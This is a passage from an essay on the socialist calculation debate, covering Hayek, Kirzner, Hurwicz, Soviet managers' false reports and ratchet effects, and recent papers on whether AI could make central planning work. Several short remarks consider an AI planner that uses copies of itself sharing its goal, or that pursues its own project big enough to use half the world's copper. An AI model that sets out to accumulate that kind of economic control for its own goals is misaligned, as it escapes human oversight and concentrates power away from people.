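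In Kirzner's account, prices are out of line when people's plans fail to match, and somebody discovers the gap and profits from it. For example, a used engine might sell for 300 in one town while its parts would fetch 500 in another. Somebody who notices this can buy engines and sell the parts until the gap narrows. Kirzner thought such profits draw attention to opportunities that nobody had set out to find. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) uses this point against Lange, whose planning board would imitate market prices while restricting the entrepreneurs who create the information in them.

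A better sensor can't record choices that people haven't made, so a planner would have to predict them accurately or run its own trials. Simulation can replace some of the physical trials that Barone had in mind, but to predict whether people will enjoy a new kind of holiday, the planner would need a very good model of those people, including how their friends' choices affect them.

A planner could also run trials, such as funding two teams to develop rival engines or selling a new product in one town before building a large factory. But one authority would decide which trials go ahead, whereas in a market an idea that nine investors think foolish can still go to a tenth. The planner might recover some of this benefit by setting aside resources for ideas it considers unlikely to work, but it would have to tolerate many failures and keep funding projects it believed were mistaken.

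Brian Albrecht, an economist who defends the informational case for markets, goes further in *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023), writing that people will never be able to articulate major innovations such as the iPhone to a central planner. This seems exaggerated, since inventors regularly explain unfinished products to investors and engineers. A more likely problem is that the planner hears the explanation and does not believe it.

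The claim about discovery is also difficult to test. Hayek acknowledged that when nobody knows the facts in advance, nobody can measure how many of them competition has missed. He thought people could only compare societies that use competition with societies that don't, and that history clearly favoured those that do. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, separates Hayek's claim that competition makes the best use of existing knowledge from his claim that it is the best way to create new knowledge. Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the other.

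Hayek's followers sometimes go further than he did. Lavoie called comprehensive planning "logically incapable" of bringing together what thousands of people know. In an earlier essay, which Martinelli quotes, Hayek granted that calculating prices mathematically was "not an impossibility in the sense that it is logically contradictory". In 1968 he accepted that a market produces less than people could if someone could gather all their knowledge in one place and enter it into a computer, but he considered this an unfair standard because nobody knows how to do it. His argument is therefore strongest as a claim about available methods, which can change.

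### How few numbers a price system needs

Hurwicz had also studied with Mises and known Lange, and he wanted to measure how much information an economic system uses. His measure was the size of the message space, roughly how many separate numbers people must exchange to confirm that an outcome is good.

Albrecht illustrates this with six traders. Three buyers value an item at $3, $2 and $1, and three sellers can supply one at a cost of $0, $1 and $2. Suppose an all-knowing outsider announces a price of $1.50 and tells each trader whether to trade. The buyers at $3 and $2 buy, the sellers at $0 and $1 sell, and the other two stay out. Each trader can check their own instruction without revealing anything about their costs or wishes, and if all of them agree, the market is in balance. The outsider has to announce six numbers, the price and five of the trades. The sixth trade follows from the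 others because the amount bought must equal the amount sold.

The count works the same way for any number of people, N, and goods, G, if money is one of the goods. One good serves as the unit of account, so there are G − 1 prices. Each person's trade in the last good follows from what they spend and receive, and the last person's trades follow from everyone else's, which leaves (N − 1)(G − 1) trades. The total is

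(G − 1) + (N − 1)(G − 1) = N(G − 1).

For 1,000 people and 100 goods, this is 99,000 numbers. Describing all of their preferences would take vastly more. If each of the 100 goods comes in ten amounts, a single person has 10^100 combinations to compare.

Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter proved in 1974 that, under certain assumptions, no procedure that always reaches an efficient outcome can use a smaller message space than competitive prices. An outcome is efficient if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The proof needs a technical condition on how messages can depend on the facts, because otherwise a procedure could send fewer numbers by packing many into the digits of one. James Jordan showed in 1982 that the competitive price system is the only procedure that achieves this minimum. Hurwicz thought these results confirmed Hayek's view that prices economise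 on information.

The theorems assume what Hurwicz called a classical environment. This excludes pollution and other side effects on third parties, public goods such as national defence, things that come only in large lumps, such as bridges, and production that gets cheaper per unit as it grows. If a cement works' cost per tonne keeps falling with size, then at a fixed price it will either produce nothing or expand forever, so no price balances supply and demand. In 1977, Hurwicz and Xavier Calsamiglia gave examples without such assumptions in which no decentralised procedure with a finite number of message variables could be efficient.

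The theorems also concern the messages needed to check that an outcome is balanced, and finding such an outcome may take many more. Herbert Scarf showed in 1960 that prices that rise with every shortage and fall with every surplus may cycle forever, even in perfectly competitive markets.

The mathematics doesn't depend on who announces the prices. Lange's board could send the same 99,000 numbers, and Albrecht accepts that a planner could at best copy the market's messages. He also points out that the theorems don't show that planners can't compute a plan. A planner that can communicate easily can send a million times the minimum amount of information if it has a reason to. The results support prices as a way to coordinate people with little communication, but they don't show whether a method that uses more would work.

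### When goods are worth more together

In *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices* (2006), the computer scientist Noam Nisan and the economist Ilya Segal studied a harder case, in which items are indivisible and the value of each can depend on what else its owner has. They proved that any exchange of messages that is certain to find the most valuable allocation must also reveal prices at which nobody would prefer a different set of items to the one they receive.

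If a procedure yields enough information to be certain of a decision, that information is also enough to set a price, even if the procedure never mentions one. Suppose two workshops share a stock of parts, and each knows only what the parts are worth to itself. They exchange messages and decide that a certain crate stays with workshop B. The messages show that workshop A could gain at most 40 roubles from the crate and that B would lose at least 60 without it. Any figure in between, such as 50, then works as a price, because A would not pay it and B would not accept it. If the messages left open that A might gain 65 while B lost only 60, nobody could be sure that the crate belonged with B.

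These prices can be more complicated than the ones in shops. Suppose a motor and a pump are worth 30 together to workshop A, which has no use for either alone. To workshop B, either one is worth 20, and so are both together. The best decision is to give both to A. To stop B from wanting one, each must cost at least 20, but then the pair costs at least 40 and A won't buy it. Separate prices for the motor and the pump therefore can't work, but charging 25 for either item alone and also 25 for the pair does.

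When any combination of items might have its own value, every combination may need its own price. With L items there are 2^L − 1 combinations, which is 1,023 for ten items and more than a billion for thirty. Nisan and Segal proved that in the worst case the amount of communication grows exponentially with the number of items, even if the aim is only to guarantee a better result than selling all the items as one bundle to the highest bidder. Faster links barely help, because a thousandfold increase in capacity allows only about ten more items.

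Of these results, this one comes closest to a hard limit on planning, but it limits markets in the same way. Ordinary prices for separate items don't lead to the best allocation of the motor and the pump either. The worst case also requires that values follow no simple pattern. If an engineer can say that each pump needs one motor and that nothing else interacts, that short description replaces a billion prices. The theorem concerns values that different parties hold privately, so it is less of a limit on a planner that pursues its own goal and knows what each combination of parts would contribute to it.

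### How much prices reveal

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz raised a problem for markets in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Suppose a trader can pay 1,000 dollars for a survey of a tin mine. If the price of tin immediately reflected all the survey's findings, other traders could learn them from the price for free. Nobody would then pay for a survey, and the price would have no information to reflect. Prices can therefore reveal only part of what the best-informed traders know, and those traders must earn enough from the rest to cover their costs.

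This rules out the strongest version of the claim that prices contain all the relevant information. Hayek did not make that claim, and wrote that the adjustments people make are "probably never 'perfect'". Kirzner went further and warned that defending markets on the grounds that prices are accurate assumes that markets have already solved the problem of dispersed knowledge. He based his own case for markets on inaccurate prices, because the errors create profits that attract people to correct them.

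Hurwicz replied to Kirzner that economic theory guarantees efficiency only once a competitive market has reached equilibrium, which some markets may never do. How quickly people correct errors is therefore an empirical question. A planner might even have an advantage with information like the mine survey, because it could pay for one survey and share it with everyone, whereas competing traders may each commission their own. The planner would still need a way to know which surveys are worth buying.

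### Coordination inside firms

The economist Herbert Simon objected that Hayek's followers exaggerate the role of prices. In *Organizations and Markets* (1991), he imagined a visitor from Mars viewing the Earth through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green. Inside firms, people follow instructions, rules and shared plans instead of prices, so Simon thought "organizational economy" would be a better name than "market economy". If firms can direct hundreds of thousands of people without internal prices, dispersed knowledge can't make central direction unworkable in general.

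Kirzner accepts that a firm is an island of central planning. He argues that firms grow until the benefits of further coordination no longer outweigh the added difficulty of finding out what is happening inside them, and that competition reveals where that point is. Hurwicz replied that nobody has proved that competition leads firms to the right size, since a merger may simply create a monopoly. Kirzner's argument still explains why a large firm is an imperfect model for a planned economy. A carmaker can compare its own workshop with outside suppliers and buy from whichever is cheaper, and if it becomes too inefficient, it loses customers to its rivals.

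Knowledge also remains scattered inside firms. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes a software developer who knows that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. The developer sees this as a technical detail, and the managers who would worry about privacy don't know about it, though nobody is hiding it. One remedy, which Gogoll takes from the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, is to give authority to the people who have the knowledge when it is hard to pass on. The firm then has to control how they use that authority.

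## The view that planners were misled by the people they relied on

The third explanation of why Soviet plans failed is that people in the factories often knew the facts the planners needed and could have written them on a form, but did better for themselves by keeping quiet or lying.

### Hidden capacity and hidden stocks

Before the Soviet archives opened, much of what economists knew about Soviet managers came from emigrants. The American economist Joseph Berliner drew on their accounts in a 1957 book. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) cites Berliner's finding that a director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the target lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200 per cent.

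These bonuses help explain why, as Linz describes, directors understated capacity and ordered too much material. Suppose a shoe factory can make 1,000 pairs a day. If the director admits this, the target will be close to 1,000, and one late delivery of leather will cost the director the bonus. If the director claims that the factory can make only 850 pairs, but gets leather for 1,000, the factory can lose several days' work and still meet its target. The planners may guess that directors pad their requests, and cut every request by 15 per cent. But then a director who asked for exactly enough leather runs short, and learns to ask for more next time.

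The spare leather protects the director only while the planners don't know about it. Unauthorised stocks were illegal, and planners who found them would have ordered the factory to use them. Harrison describes a textile factory near Vladimir that met its 1952 plan with machines the plan did not include. In 1958 a cotton farm in Uzbekistan reported high yields by leaving some of its fields out of the figures. Harrison found few such cases, perhaps because hidden reserves usually worked. Those he found came to light because an insider reported the manager for other abuses.

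### Why managers held back output

Planners could ignore what managers told them and judge a factory by what it produced. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes using current results to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. This practice gives managers a reason to hold back production, because a good year brings a harder target. Economists call this response the ratchet effect.

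Weitzman's adjustment rule can be written as

next target = current target + normal increase + λ × (output − current target),

where λ is the share of any extra output that the planners add to the next target. Suppose λ is one half, the normal increase is zero, and a foundry has a target of 100 tonnes. Its manager earns 100 roubles for meeting the target and 10 for each tonne above it. Extra output also costs the manager trouble, such as arguments over overtime. The first tonne above 100 causes trouble worth 1 rouble, the second 2 roubles, and so on. The manager will leave after two years, and so has no reason to hold back in the second year and makes 110 tonnes.

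| | 110 tonnes in year one | 104 tonnes in year one |
|---|---|---|
| Year one: bonus minus trouble | 200 − 55 = 145 | 140 − 10 = 130 |
| Target for year two | 105 | 102 |
| Year two: bonus minus trouble | 150 − 55 = 95 | 180 − 55 = 125 |
| Total for the manager | 240 | 255 |

Holding back six tonnes in the first year leaves the manager 15 roubles better off. Each extra tonne brings in 10 roubles at once but takes away 5 the next year, so it is worth making only if it causes less than 5 roubles' worth of trouble. The planners lose the six tonnes and get a false idea of what the foundry can do.

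The effect is stronger for a manager who stays. An extra tonne this year raises the target by half a tonne next year, a quarter of a tonne the year after, and so on, for a total of one tonne. The manager eventually gives back the entire bonus and gains only by getting the money sooner. If the manager discounts future income at a rate r, the extra tonne is worth only r/(r + λ) of the bonus. With r at 10 per cent and λ at one half, that is a sixth, so a bonus of 10 roubles motivates the manager about as well as 1.67 roubles would without the ratchet.

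Managers do not always understate their capacity. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (Bain, Miller and colleagues, 1987) showed that managers with a fixed bonus and a reward for extra output do so only under certain conditions. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found in laboratory experiments that the ratchet effect was substantial without competition in the labour market and almost disappeared with it. The Soviet case was closer to the one without competition, because a director who disliked a target could not move the factory to another ministry.

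Where the effect does occur, it can be large. In 2016, the biggest drinks company in Chile moved about half its salespeople from goals set by their supervisors to goals set by a common formula. Some supervisors had been raising goals sharply after good months, while others had hardly raised them. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, used these differences to estimate that reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19 per cent on average. They estimated that ending it completely would raise sales by 34 to 39 per cent, but treated this as an upper bound because the company would have to convince its staff that it would never again use past results to set goals.

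### Why the state rescued firms that lost money

The Hungarian economist János Kornai argued in 1980 that enterprises in socialist states had a soft budget constraint, meaning that an enterprise that spent more than it earned could expect the state to cover the difference. Suppose a boiler works spends 12 million roubles and earns 10 million. The ministry could let it close, but power stations are waiting for the boilers, so it pays the missing 2 million. The director expects this and has little reason to save steel. If every director thinks this way, together they will ask for more steel than the country can make.

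Soft budgets also make requests for materials less informative. A private firm has to pay for any excess steel it orders, so its order is some evidence that the steel is useful. An order from the boiler works mainly shows that the director wants more steel.

*Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison 2005), a survey of research in the Stalin-era archives, supports Kornai's account. Soviet industrial trusts were already moving money from profitable enterprises to loss-making ones in the mid-1920s. The government passed laws to stop these rescues but quickly abandoned the laws, because it cared more about its industrial and military goals than about financial discipline. But directors had to lobby for the money, and those who ran up losses could lose their jobs even though their enterprises stayed open.

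Better information would not necessarily have stopped the rescues. A ministry that knew exactly how much the boiler works was losing would still have needed the boilers. To end the rescues, it would have had to convince directors that it would close the works, and they would have doubted any such threat.

### Why quality fell

A target measures only part of what planners want. A glassworks with a target in tonnes does best by making thick panes, while one with a target in square metres does best by making thin panes that break. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss the general problem, using the example of a worker who is paid per item and neglects the machine that makes the items.

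The Soviet state set targets for food and timber by weight or volume, but most industrial targets in roubles at fixed plan prices, because factories made too many different products to add up any other way. This gave managers a reason to push up prices. Gregory and Harrison write that factories introduced new products partly to escape the fixed prices on old ones. They also cite an aircraft factory whose managers were reprimanded for poor work in 1934 and, days later, rewarded for fulfilling the plan in roubles.

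Harrison describes a more extreme case in the industrial city of Cheliabinsk. In the last days of 1960, city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although the buildings lacked such things as floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roofs. The city administration had already shared out a million-rouble bonus for its supposed success the year before.

### What the archives show about false reports

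Directors had reason to lie both before the plan was final and when the results were due. At first they understated what their factories could make, and later some overstated what they had made. Russians called the imaginary goods in the later reports *pripiski*, or "add-ons".

Emigrants had described small add-ons as common and large ones as rare, because large ones were dangerous. Harrison tested this against two sets of secret records: summaries of 59 trials from a campaign against false reporting in 1946 and 1947, and 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 that Communist Party investigators considered proven. The fraud averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the only ten trials whose records give this share, and 22 per cent in the party cases that give it. The average loss to the state was about 125,000 roubles in the trials and 1.7 million in the party cases, when average monthly pay was between about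 570 and 1,000 roubles.

These figures show that large frauds happened and that some went on for months. They don't show how much of all Soviet output was imaginary, because officials probably chose the more serious cases to record, and successful frauds left no file. The figures also cast doubt on what the economist Alec Nove called the law of equal cheating, the assumption that managers exaggerated by about the same amount every year, which would leave official growth rates roughly right. Harrison found that cases came in waves, the largest of them in 1960, and that the average fraud was bigger in years with more cases. Planners therefore could not correct the reports by taking off a fixed percentage.

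Many of the frauds needed help from people who should have exposed them. On 31 August 1943, a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its August target, which it did not reach until 15 September. The provincial party secretary found out and told the director to catch up quietly. The factory then reported September's plan complete two weeks before it was, and won third prize in a national competition. Harrison thinks the scheme was probably exposed because the workers knew they had not earned the prize and began to grumble.

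In November 1960, farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine were short of potatoes. Local officials wrote receipts for 2,000 tonnes that the farms would supposedly store until spring, and the state buying office paid 680,000 roubles for them. In spring there were no potatoes, so under the agreement the farms had to buy them back at the retail price, for 1.4 million roubles. On paper, the farms had met their plan and the buying office had bought and sold 2,000 tonnes at a profit. In fact, the farms had lost 720,000 roubles, and the industrial towns of eastern Ukraine went without the food.

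National leaders sometimes encouraged such reports. Around 1959 the party leader of Riazan province promised an enormous increase in meat deliveries. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev praised the promise in public, and other provinces made similar ones. Farms slaughtered their breeding stock, and provinces counted the same meat more than once as it passed between them. The scandal broke in January 1961, and the Riazan leader shot himself. Better reports might have exposed the fraud sooner, but Khrushchev had staked his own reputation on the promise being met.

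### Bargaining over the plan

Ministries misled Gosplan much as factories misled ministries. Gregory and Harrison report that ministries proposed modest targets to Gosplan while quietly setting tougher ones for their own enterprises. They withheld enterprise plans, sometimes citing national security, and submitted proposals late so that superiors had less time to change them. Gosplan complained in April 1933 that the ministries' plans were too incomplete to use. Arms suppliers told the defence ministry that their costs were too secret for it to see.

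Stalin tried to solve this by making Gosplan responsible for reporting the truth and making others responsible for results. Gosplan's officials could keep his trust even when output looked bad. The careers of two of his colleagues suggest that this distinction mattered. Sergo Ordzhonikidze led the party's campaign against disloyal managers, but began to defend them when he became minister of heavy industry. Lazar Kaganovich looked after the interests of the whole state as head of a committee overseeing transport, then demanded more rails and investment as soon as he became transport minister. The change probably came from their new responsibilities, since neither man's character is likely to have changed so quickly.

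Capitalist companies have a similar problem. In *Paying People to Lie*, Jensen (2003) argues that when pay depends on meeting a budget, both superiors and subordinates lie while drawing it up, and the company loses the unbiased information it needs to coordinate its parts. Such a company may eventually lose business to its rivals, but Soviet ministries faced no such threat.

### What it costs to learn the truth

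In his work on message spaces, Leonid Hurwicz measured how much people need to communicate. He also studied how to get them to communicate honestly. He called a system incentive compatible if the people in it do best for themselves by following its rules, for example by reporting truthfully.

Roger Myerson and other economists later showed that a planner looking for the best system needs to consider only systems in which directors have no reason to lie. Suppose every director tells a predictable lie under some complicated set of forms and bonuses. The planner could instead ask for the truth and promise to treat each honest answer exactly as it would have treated the corresponding lie. Directors would then gain nothing by lying, and the results would be the same as before. The argument assumes that the planner keeps its promises.

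Planners may still have to pay for honesty. Suppose they want 100 tonnes of castings from a foundry. Each tonne costs the foundry 6 roubles to make if its furnaces are old and 4 if they are new, and only the foundry knows which it has. If the planners also knew, they would pay 600 roubles if the furnaces were old and 400 if they were new. Since they don't know, they have to offer 600 to be sure of getting the castings, so a foundry with new furnaces makes a profit of 200 roubles.

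The planners can reduce this payment by ordering less from a foundry that reports old furnaces, say 60 tonnes for 360 roubles. A foundry with new furnaces could make those 60 tonnes for 240, so it would gain 120 by lying. The planners therefore offer 520 roubles for 100 tonnes to a foundry that reports new furnaces, so it gains the same 120 by telling the truth. The planners save 80 roubles if the furnaces are new but get 40 fewer tonnes of castings if the furnaces are old.

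A supercomputer would get the same answer to these sums as a person with a pencil. The planners have to pay because the foundry knows something they don't and can profit from it. They could pay less if they inspected the furnaces or had several foundries bid for the work. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) derive the same trade-off for a planner facing a firm of unknown productivity in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*.

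The model then adds a second year and assumes that the planner cannot promise to ignore what it learned in the first. If the foundry admits this year that its furnaces are new, it will get only 400 roubles next year. The planner must either pay more for the truth in the first year or go without it. Bhaskar (2014) traces the ratchet effect to the same conflict: adjusting a target to new information makes sense once the information has arrived, but expecting that adjustment weakens effort beforehand.

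A planner that learns more from every result may therefore give people more reason to hide what they can do, unless it can commit to not using what it learns. But Hwang (2018), in *Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect*, shows in a model that the ratchet effect is weaker when superiors already have a good idea of what is achievable, because they rely less on last year's output. Better engineering models might help a planner by giving it this knowledge in advance.

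Stalin's government often used threats instead of paying people to be honest and work hard, but threats had drawbacks too. To punish the right people, the government had to know who was shirking or lying. In eight industrial ministries in 1947, according to Gregory and Harrison, nearly a third of a million workers left their jobs illegally, but the courts convicted fewer than 55,000. Managers covered up lateness and absence to keep their workers' goodwill. The courts and camps also punished many innocent people, so working hard did little to protect people from punishment.

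### How far this differs from Hayek's argument

Nobody can deceive a planner who observes everything, so the incentive problem exists only because knowledge is scattered in the way Hayek described. But Hayek's problem would remain even if everyone were honest, as it did with the storekeeper's misfit bearings.

The Soviet archives contain evidence of both problems. Gregory and Harrison write that the leaders could not gather or process the information they needed for efficient decisions. Some of it was missing because ministries often began large projects without studying whether they would work. Some of it was available but withheld, as when building contractors refused to let auditors see their costs. Most of the frauds in Harrison's records fall into the second group. In one case, 76 officials knew about a fraud. The officials at Ovruch needed no special skill to see that the potatoes were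 missing, and facts like these would have fitted easily into a telegram.

A factory's capacity is harder to observe than its output. A camera can show that a lathe turns out 40 parts an hour, but not whether it could make 50 with a different operator or a sharper tool. Soviet officials tried to set normal rates of work by technical criteria, but Gregory and Harrison report that these attempts were fruitless. A director also has little reason to try running the lathe faster if he expects a higher target as a result. Nobody then knows what the lathe can do, so the incentive problem also creates a lack of knowledge.

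The incentive problem is still a separate explanation, because its remedies are different. An independent count of the potatoes would have exposed the fraud at Ovruch without any advance in computing or any way to record unspoken skills. But a count works only if the person doing it has no reason to join the fraud, and the Soviet Union had few such people.

An AI planner might escape much of this problem by using copies of itself that shared its goal to carry out its orders, since they would have no bonuses or careers of their own to protect. If it relied on people to run the foundries and count the stocks, it would still have to reward their honesty, check their reports or accept that some would be false.

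## The view that AI can turn local knowledge into data

Hayek believed that much of the knowledge an economy needs could never reach a planner, because people could not put it into words or send it in time. Some economists now think AI has weakened this premise. A machine can learn a skill from recordings of people using it, and its owner can copy the result anywhere in the world.

A model trained on photographs and records of thousands of repairs might recognise which of the misfit bearings in the storekeeper's crate a fitter could grind down. The planners could then find the crate from a picture taken at a stock check, even if the storekeeper had never mentioned it and could not have explained why the bearings would fit.

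Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways in which AI makes knowledge easier to move:

- It makes written knowledge easier to find and use, for example by reading scanned archives.
- It picks up skills that people could not explain, as when self-driving cars learn from recorded journeys.
- It finds patterns that nobody knew about, such as signs of fraud in millions of card payments.

Patterns that appear only in combined data are the most awkward case for Hayek's argument. He assumed that the person on the spot knows things the centre doesn't, but the combined records of a thousand shops may clearly show a fraud spread too thinly for any one shop to notice.

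### Headquarters and two cafés

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. They treat what each manager knows about local tastes as an asset, like the ovens, and ask who should own the cafés.

Managers must work to learn what their customers want. No contract can specify this effort, because nobody knows beforehand what there is to learn. Afterwards the three parties bargain over the profits, and a party that could do well without the others gets a larger share. Each party bears the full burden of its effort but gets only part of the benefit, so they all make too little effort, and the best arrangement is the one that encourages the most.

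The model divides the profits by a rule called the Shapley value. Each party's share is the amount its arrival adds to the profits, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could arrive. In half of these orders, a manager arrives before headquarters and can only work alone, because the model does not let the two managers team up without headquarters. In one sixth, only headquarters is there when the manager arrives. In the remaining third, the manager arrives last and adds the same amount whoever owns the cafés, so these orders can be left out of the comparison.

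In an invented example, an extra hour spent learning local tastes adds $60 to profits if the manager works with headquarters, but only $12 if the manager runs the café alone. The manager's local autonomy, α, is $12 divided by $60, or 0.2.

If the managers own their cafés, a manager earns one sixth of $60 plus half of $12, or $16, from the hour. If headquarters owns them, a manager alone has no café to run, so he or she earns only one sixth of $60, or $10.

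As long as the knowledge stays in the managers' heads, ownership by headquarters weakens the managers' incentives and leaves headquarters' own unchanged. Owning the second café doesn't help headquarters when it works with the first manager, because that café is useless without what its own manager knows. Proposition 2 of the paper is that if local knowledge is not transferable, the people who have it should own the assets that depend on it.

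Now suppose AI records what both managers know. Headquarters can then own each café and the knowledge needed to run it, and can coordinate the two cafés even when it is working with only one of the managers. For example, it might send one café's unsold pastries to the other. Let coordination multiply the value of the manager's hour by λ, the coordination gain. Under headquarters, the manager now earns one sixth of $60 × λ for the hour.

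| What the extra hour earns the manager | Managers own the cafés | Headquarters owns the cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge not transferable | $16 | $10 |
| Knowledge transferable, λ = 1.5 | $16 | $15 |
| Knowledge transferable, λ = 2 | $16 | $20 |

Managers have more reason to work under headquarters once λ is above 1.6. In general, this happens when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which gives Proposition 1:

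λ > 1 + 3α.

Owning the cafés also gives headquarters at least as much reason to make an effort as it would have without owning them. The condition is therefore sufficient for central ownership to be better, but not necessary. Any gain from coordination is enough if managers can achieve nothing alone, but coordination has to more than quadruple the value of their work if they do as well alone as with headquarters.

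### How much headquarters can take in

Recorded knowledge is of little use to headquarters if it can't process the records in time. Suppose there are N cafés and headquarters can process information about only K of them. With managers who are all alike, Proposition 3 states that central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of a manager's work by about 12 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, by 2.4 if it can handle 50, and by 1.2 if it can handle all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, the number of cafés headquarters can handle, because models can process hundreds of pages at once and look up facts in large databases.

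The formula probably exaggerates how much limited capacity matters, because it assumes that the manager of a café that headquarters owns but has no time for gains nothing from working with headquarters. A sensible headquarters would let that manager carry on as before. If the 90 neglected cafés kept the ordinary value of working with headquarters, the coordination gain needed with a capacity of ten would fall from about 12 to about 3.

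Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also assume in their model that coordination is worth the same whichever cafés take part and however many there are, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Two cafés can share pastries if they are in the same street but not if they are 2,000 kilometres apart.

### Is this Hayek's problem?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present Proposition 2 as a formal version of Hayek's argument, but it reaches his conclusion through different reasoning. In the model, all three parties end up working together and using everything they know, whoever owns the cafés. Ownership affects only how hard they try to learn things beforehand. Headquarters never makes a bad decision for lack of information. The model is therefore closer to the incentive problem than to the knowledge problem.

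The view also assumes that transferring knowledge takes no effort and that nobody resists. A café manager might realise that teaching the system makes them easier to replace and hold back their best tricks, much as Soviet factory directors hid spare capacity. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralisation could give people less reason to acquire skills. That would matter to a planner that still relied on people to learn new things.

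In a published comment on the paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb had "quibbles" with its leap from a model of firms to conclusions about Hayek and socialism. The paper's main predictions are that firms will grow, industries will become more concentrated and local managers will lose autonomy. These are more modest than its title suggests, because all three could happen in a market economy.

### Headquarters' knowledge can spread too

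Goldfarb's main objection in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* is that knowledge can flow outwards from the centre as well as inwards. Goldfarb points out that much of the unspoken skill in a franchise is at headquarters, such as in marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out many of the local decisions. If AI can copy what headquarters knows, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain.

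In the café example, suppose AI gives managers most of the skills they used to get from headquarters, so that an hour's effort alone is worth $36 instead of $12. Local autonomy rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the coordination gain needed for central ownership rises from 1.6 to 2.8. If the actual gain is 2, an hour earns the manager $28 as an owner and $20 under headquarters, so Proposition 1 no longer favours headquarters. In the model, AI can strengthen the case for either central or local ownership, depending on whose knowledge it copies.

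Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this possibility but think central control will still be more attractive where decisions depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb replies that independent businesses can coordinate through a platform. Online marketplaces already provide small sellers with payments, logistics and data while letting them decide what to sell.

This reply relies on many people having access to AI of similar quality, rather than on any weakness in AI. Goldfarb considers such access likely because earlier computing technologies spread quickly and several companies offer competing models. The reply would fail if one organisation, or one AI, were far ahead of everyone else. It also suggests only that independent businesses might do well without a central planner, not that a central planner would plan badly.

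### Limits that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept

In September 2025, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conceded that people still have some advantages over AI, including physical skills such as folding laundry and social skills such as reading a brief facial expression. They also noted that AI does worse in rare situations, for which it has little data, and that people often need fewer examples to learn something new. They expect all these advantages to shrink, so none would be a lasting obstacle to planning.

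A large organisation sometimes has more experience of rare situations than the person on the spot. If a certain fault occurs in any one lift about once in 50 years, a local mechanic may never see it, but an organisation that monitors 10,000 lifts will see it about 200 times a year. Pooling experience doesn't help with facts peculiar to one place, such as an access road that floods every April. The planner needs somebody or something there to notice them.

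Two of their other concessions would apply to any AI, however capable. First, signals take time to travel and links can fail, so a distant controller will sometimes be too slow. A rover on Mars, for example, has to avoid a rock without waiting for instructions from Earth. Second, machines can't write a plan that covers every event, partly because other machines keep causing new events, so a local machine may need authority to act when something unforeseen happens. Both limits favour local decisions, but the local decision-maker could be a copy of the central AI. The limits therefore restrict how a planner can organise its work more than what it can achieve.

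Laws and preferences may keep people in charge too. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop a company from pooling its data, and people may want a human judge to pass sentence even if a machine would do it well.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also think local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence and innovation, when a quick response to local information is especially valuable. Similarly, according to an IMF article (2025), Soviet planners could manage standardised operations but faltered when technology was uncertain, because they had nothing to compare a factory's performance with. This is a serious caveat for anyone with an ambitious plan, since building something new usually involves both uncertain technology and a lack of comparisons.

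### Predicting what people want

The Financial Times commentator Martin Sandbu goes much further than Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. In a column excerpted in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), he suggests that AI could make a planned socialist economy realistic for the first time. The economist Craig Pirrong quotes the boldest part of the argument in his reply, Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*. Sandbu thinks AI may go beyond prices altogether by predicting who wants, needs or can produce what, and at what cost, better than prices can summarise it.

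This view has some merit because prices leave out a lot of information. If somebody buys a concert ticket for $50, the sale doesn't show whether they would have paid $51 or $500. Prices also combine how much people want things with how much money they have. Suppose a nurse who works nights and a rich man who visits the city twice a year both want the last flat near a hospital. The rich man will probably outbid the nurse, but a planner that could predict how much each would benefit might give the nurse the flat.

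Pirrong's best reply is that a planner could predict what people want from data on millions of purchases, but would stop getting that data if it allocated goods itself, because people would no longer make those purchases. At first it could rely on old records. After ten years there would be many new goods that nobody had ever chosen over anything else, and the planner would know only what people had accepted.

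This objection would apply to any AI, because intelligence can't recover a choice that nobody made. But it applies fully only if the planner abolishes choice. Lange's proposal kept a market for consumer goods, and an AI planner could do the same, or give a few thousand households money to spend and watch what they bought. It could compute shadow prices for machinery if it had accurate production data. The objection is weakest against an AI pursuing its own project inside a market economy, because other people go on trading and the AI can look up the prices. But if the project grew until it used half the world's copper, the price of copper would largely reflect the AI's own orders.

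Some of Pirrong's other objections depend on how present AI works. He writes that AI is limited to the history in its training data, while machines break and workers find better ways to use them. But a system with a live feed from the machine could detect a breakdown as soon as the operator did. Pirrong makes a stronger point when he asks why AI could easily learn what employees know when firms find it so hard. Accounting systems and bonus schemes exist largely because employees keep things to themselves, and a more intelligent employer would still face that problem.

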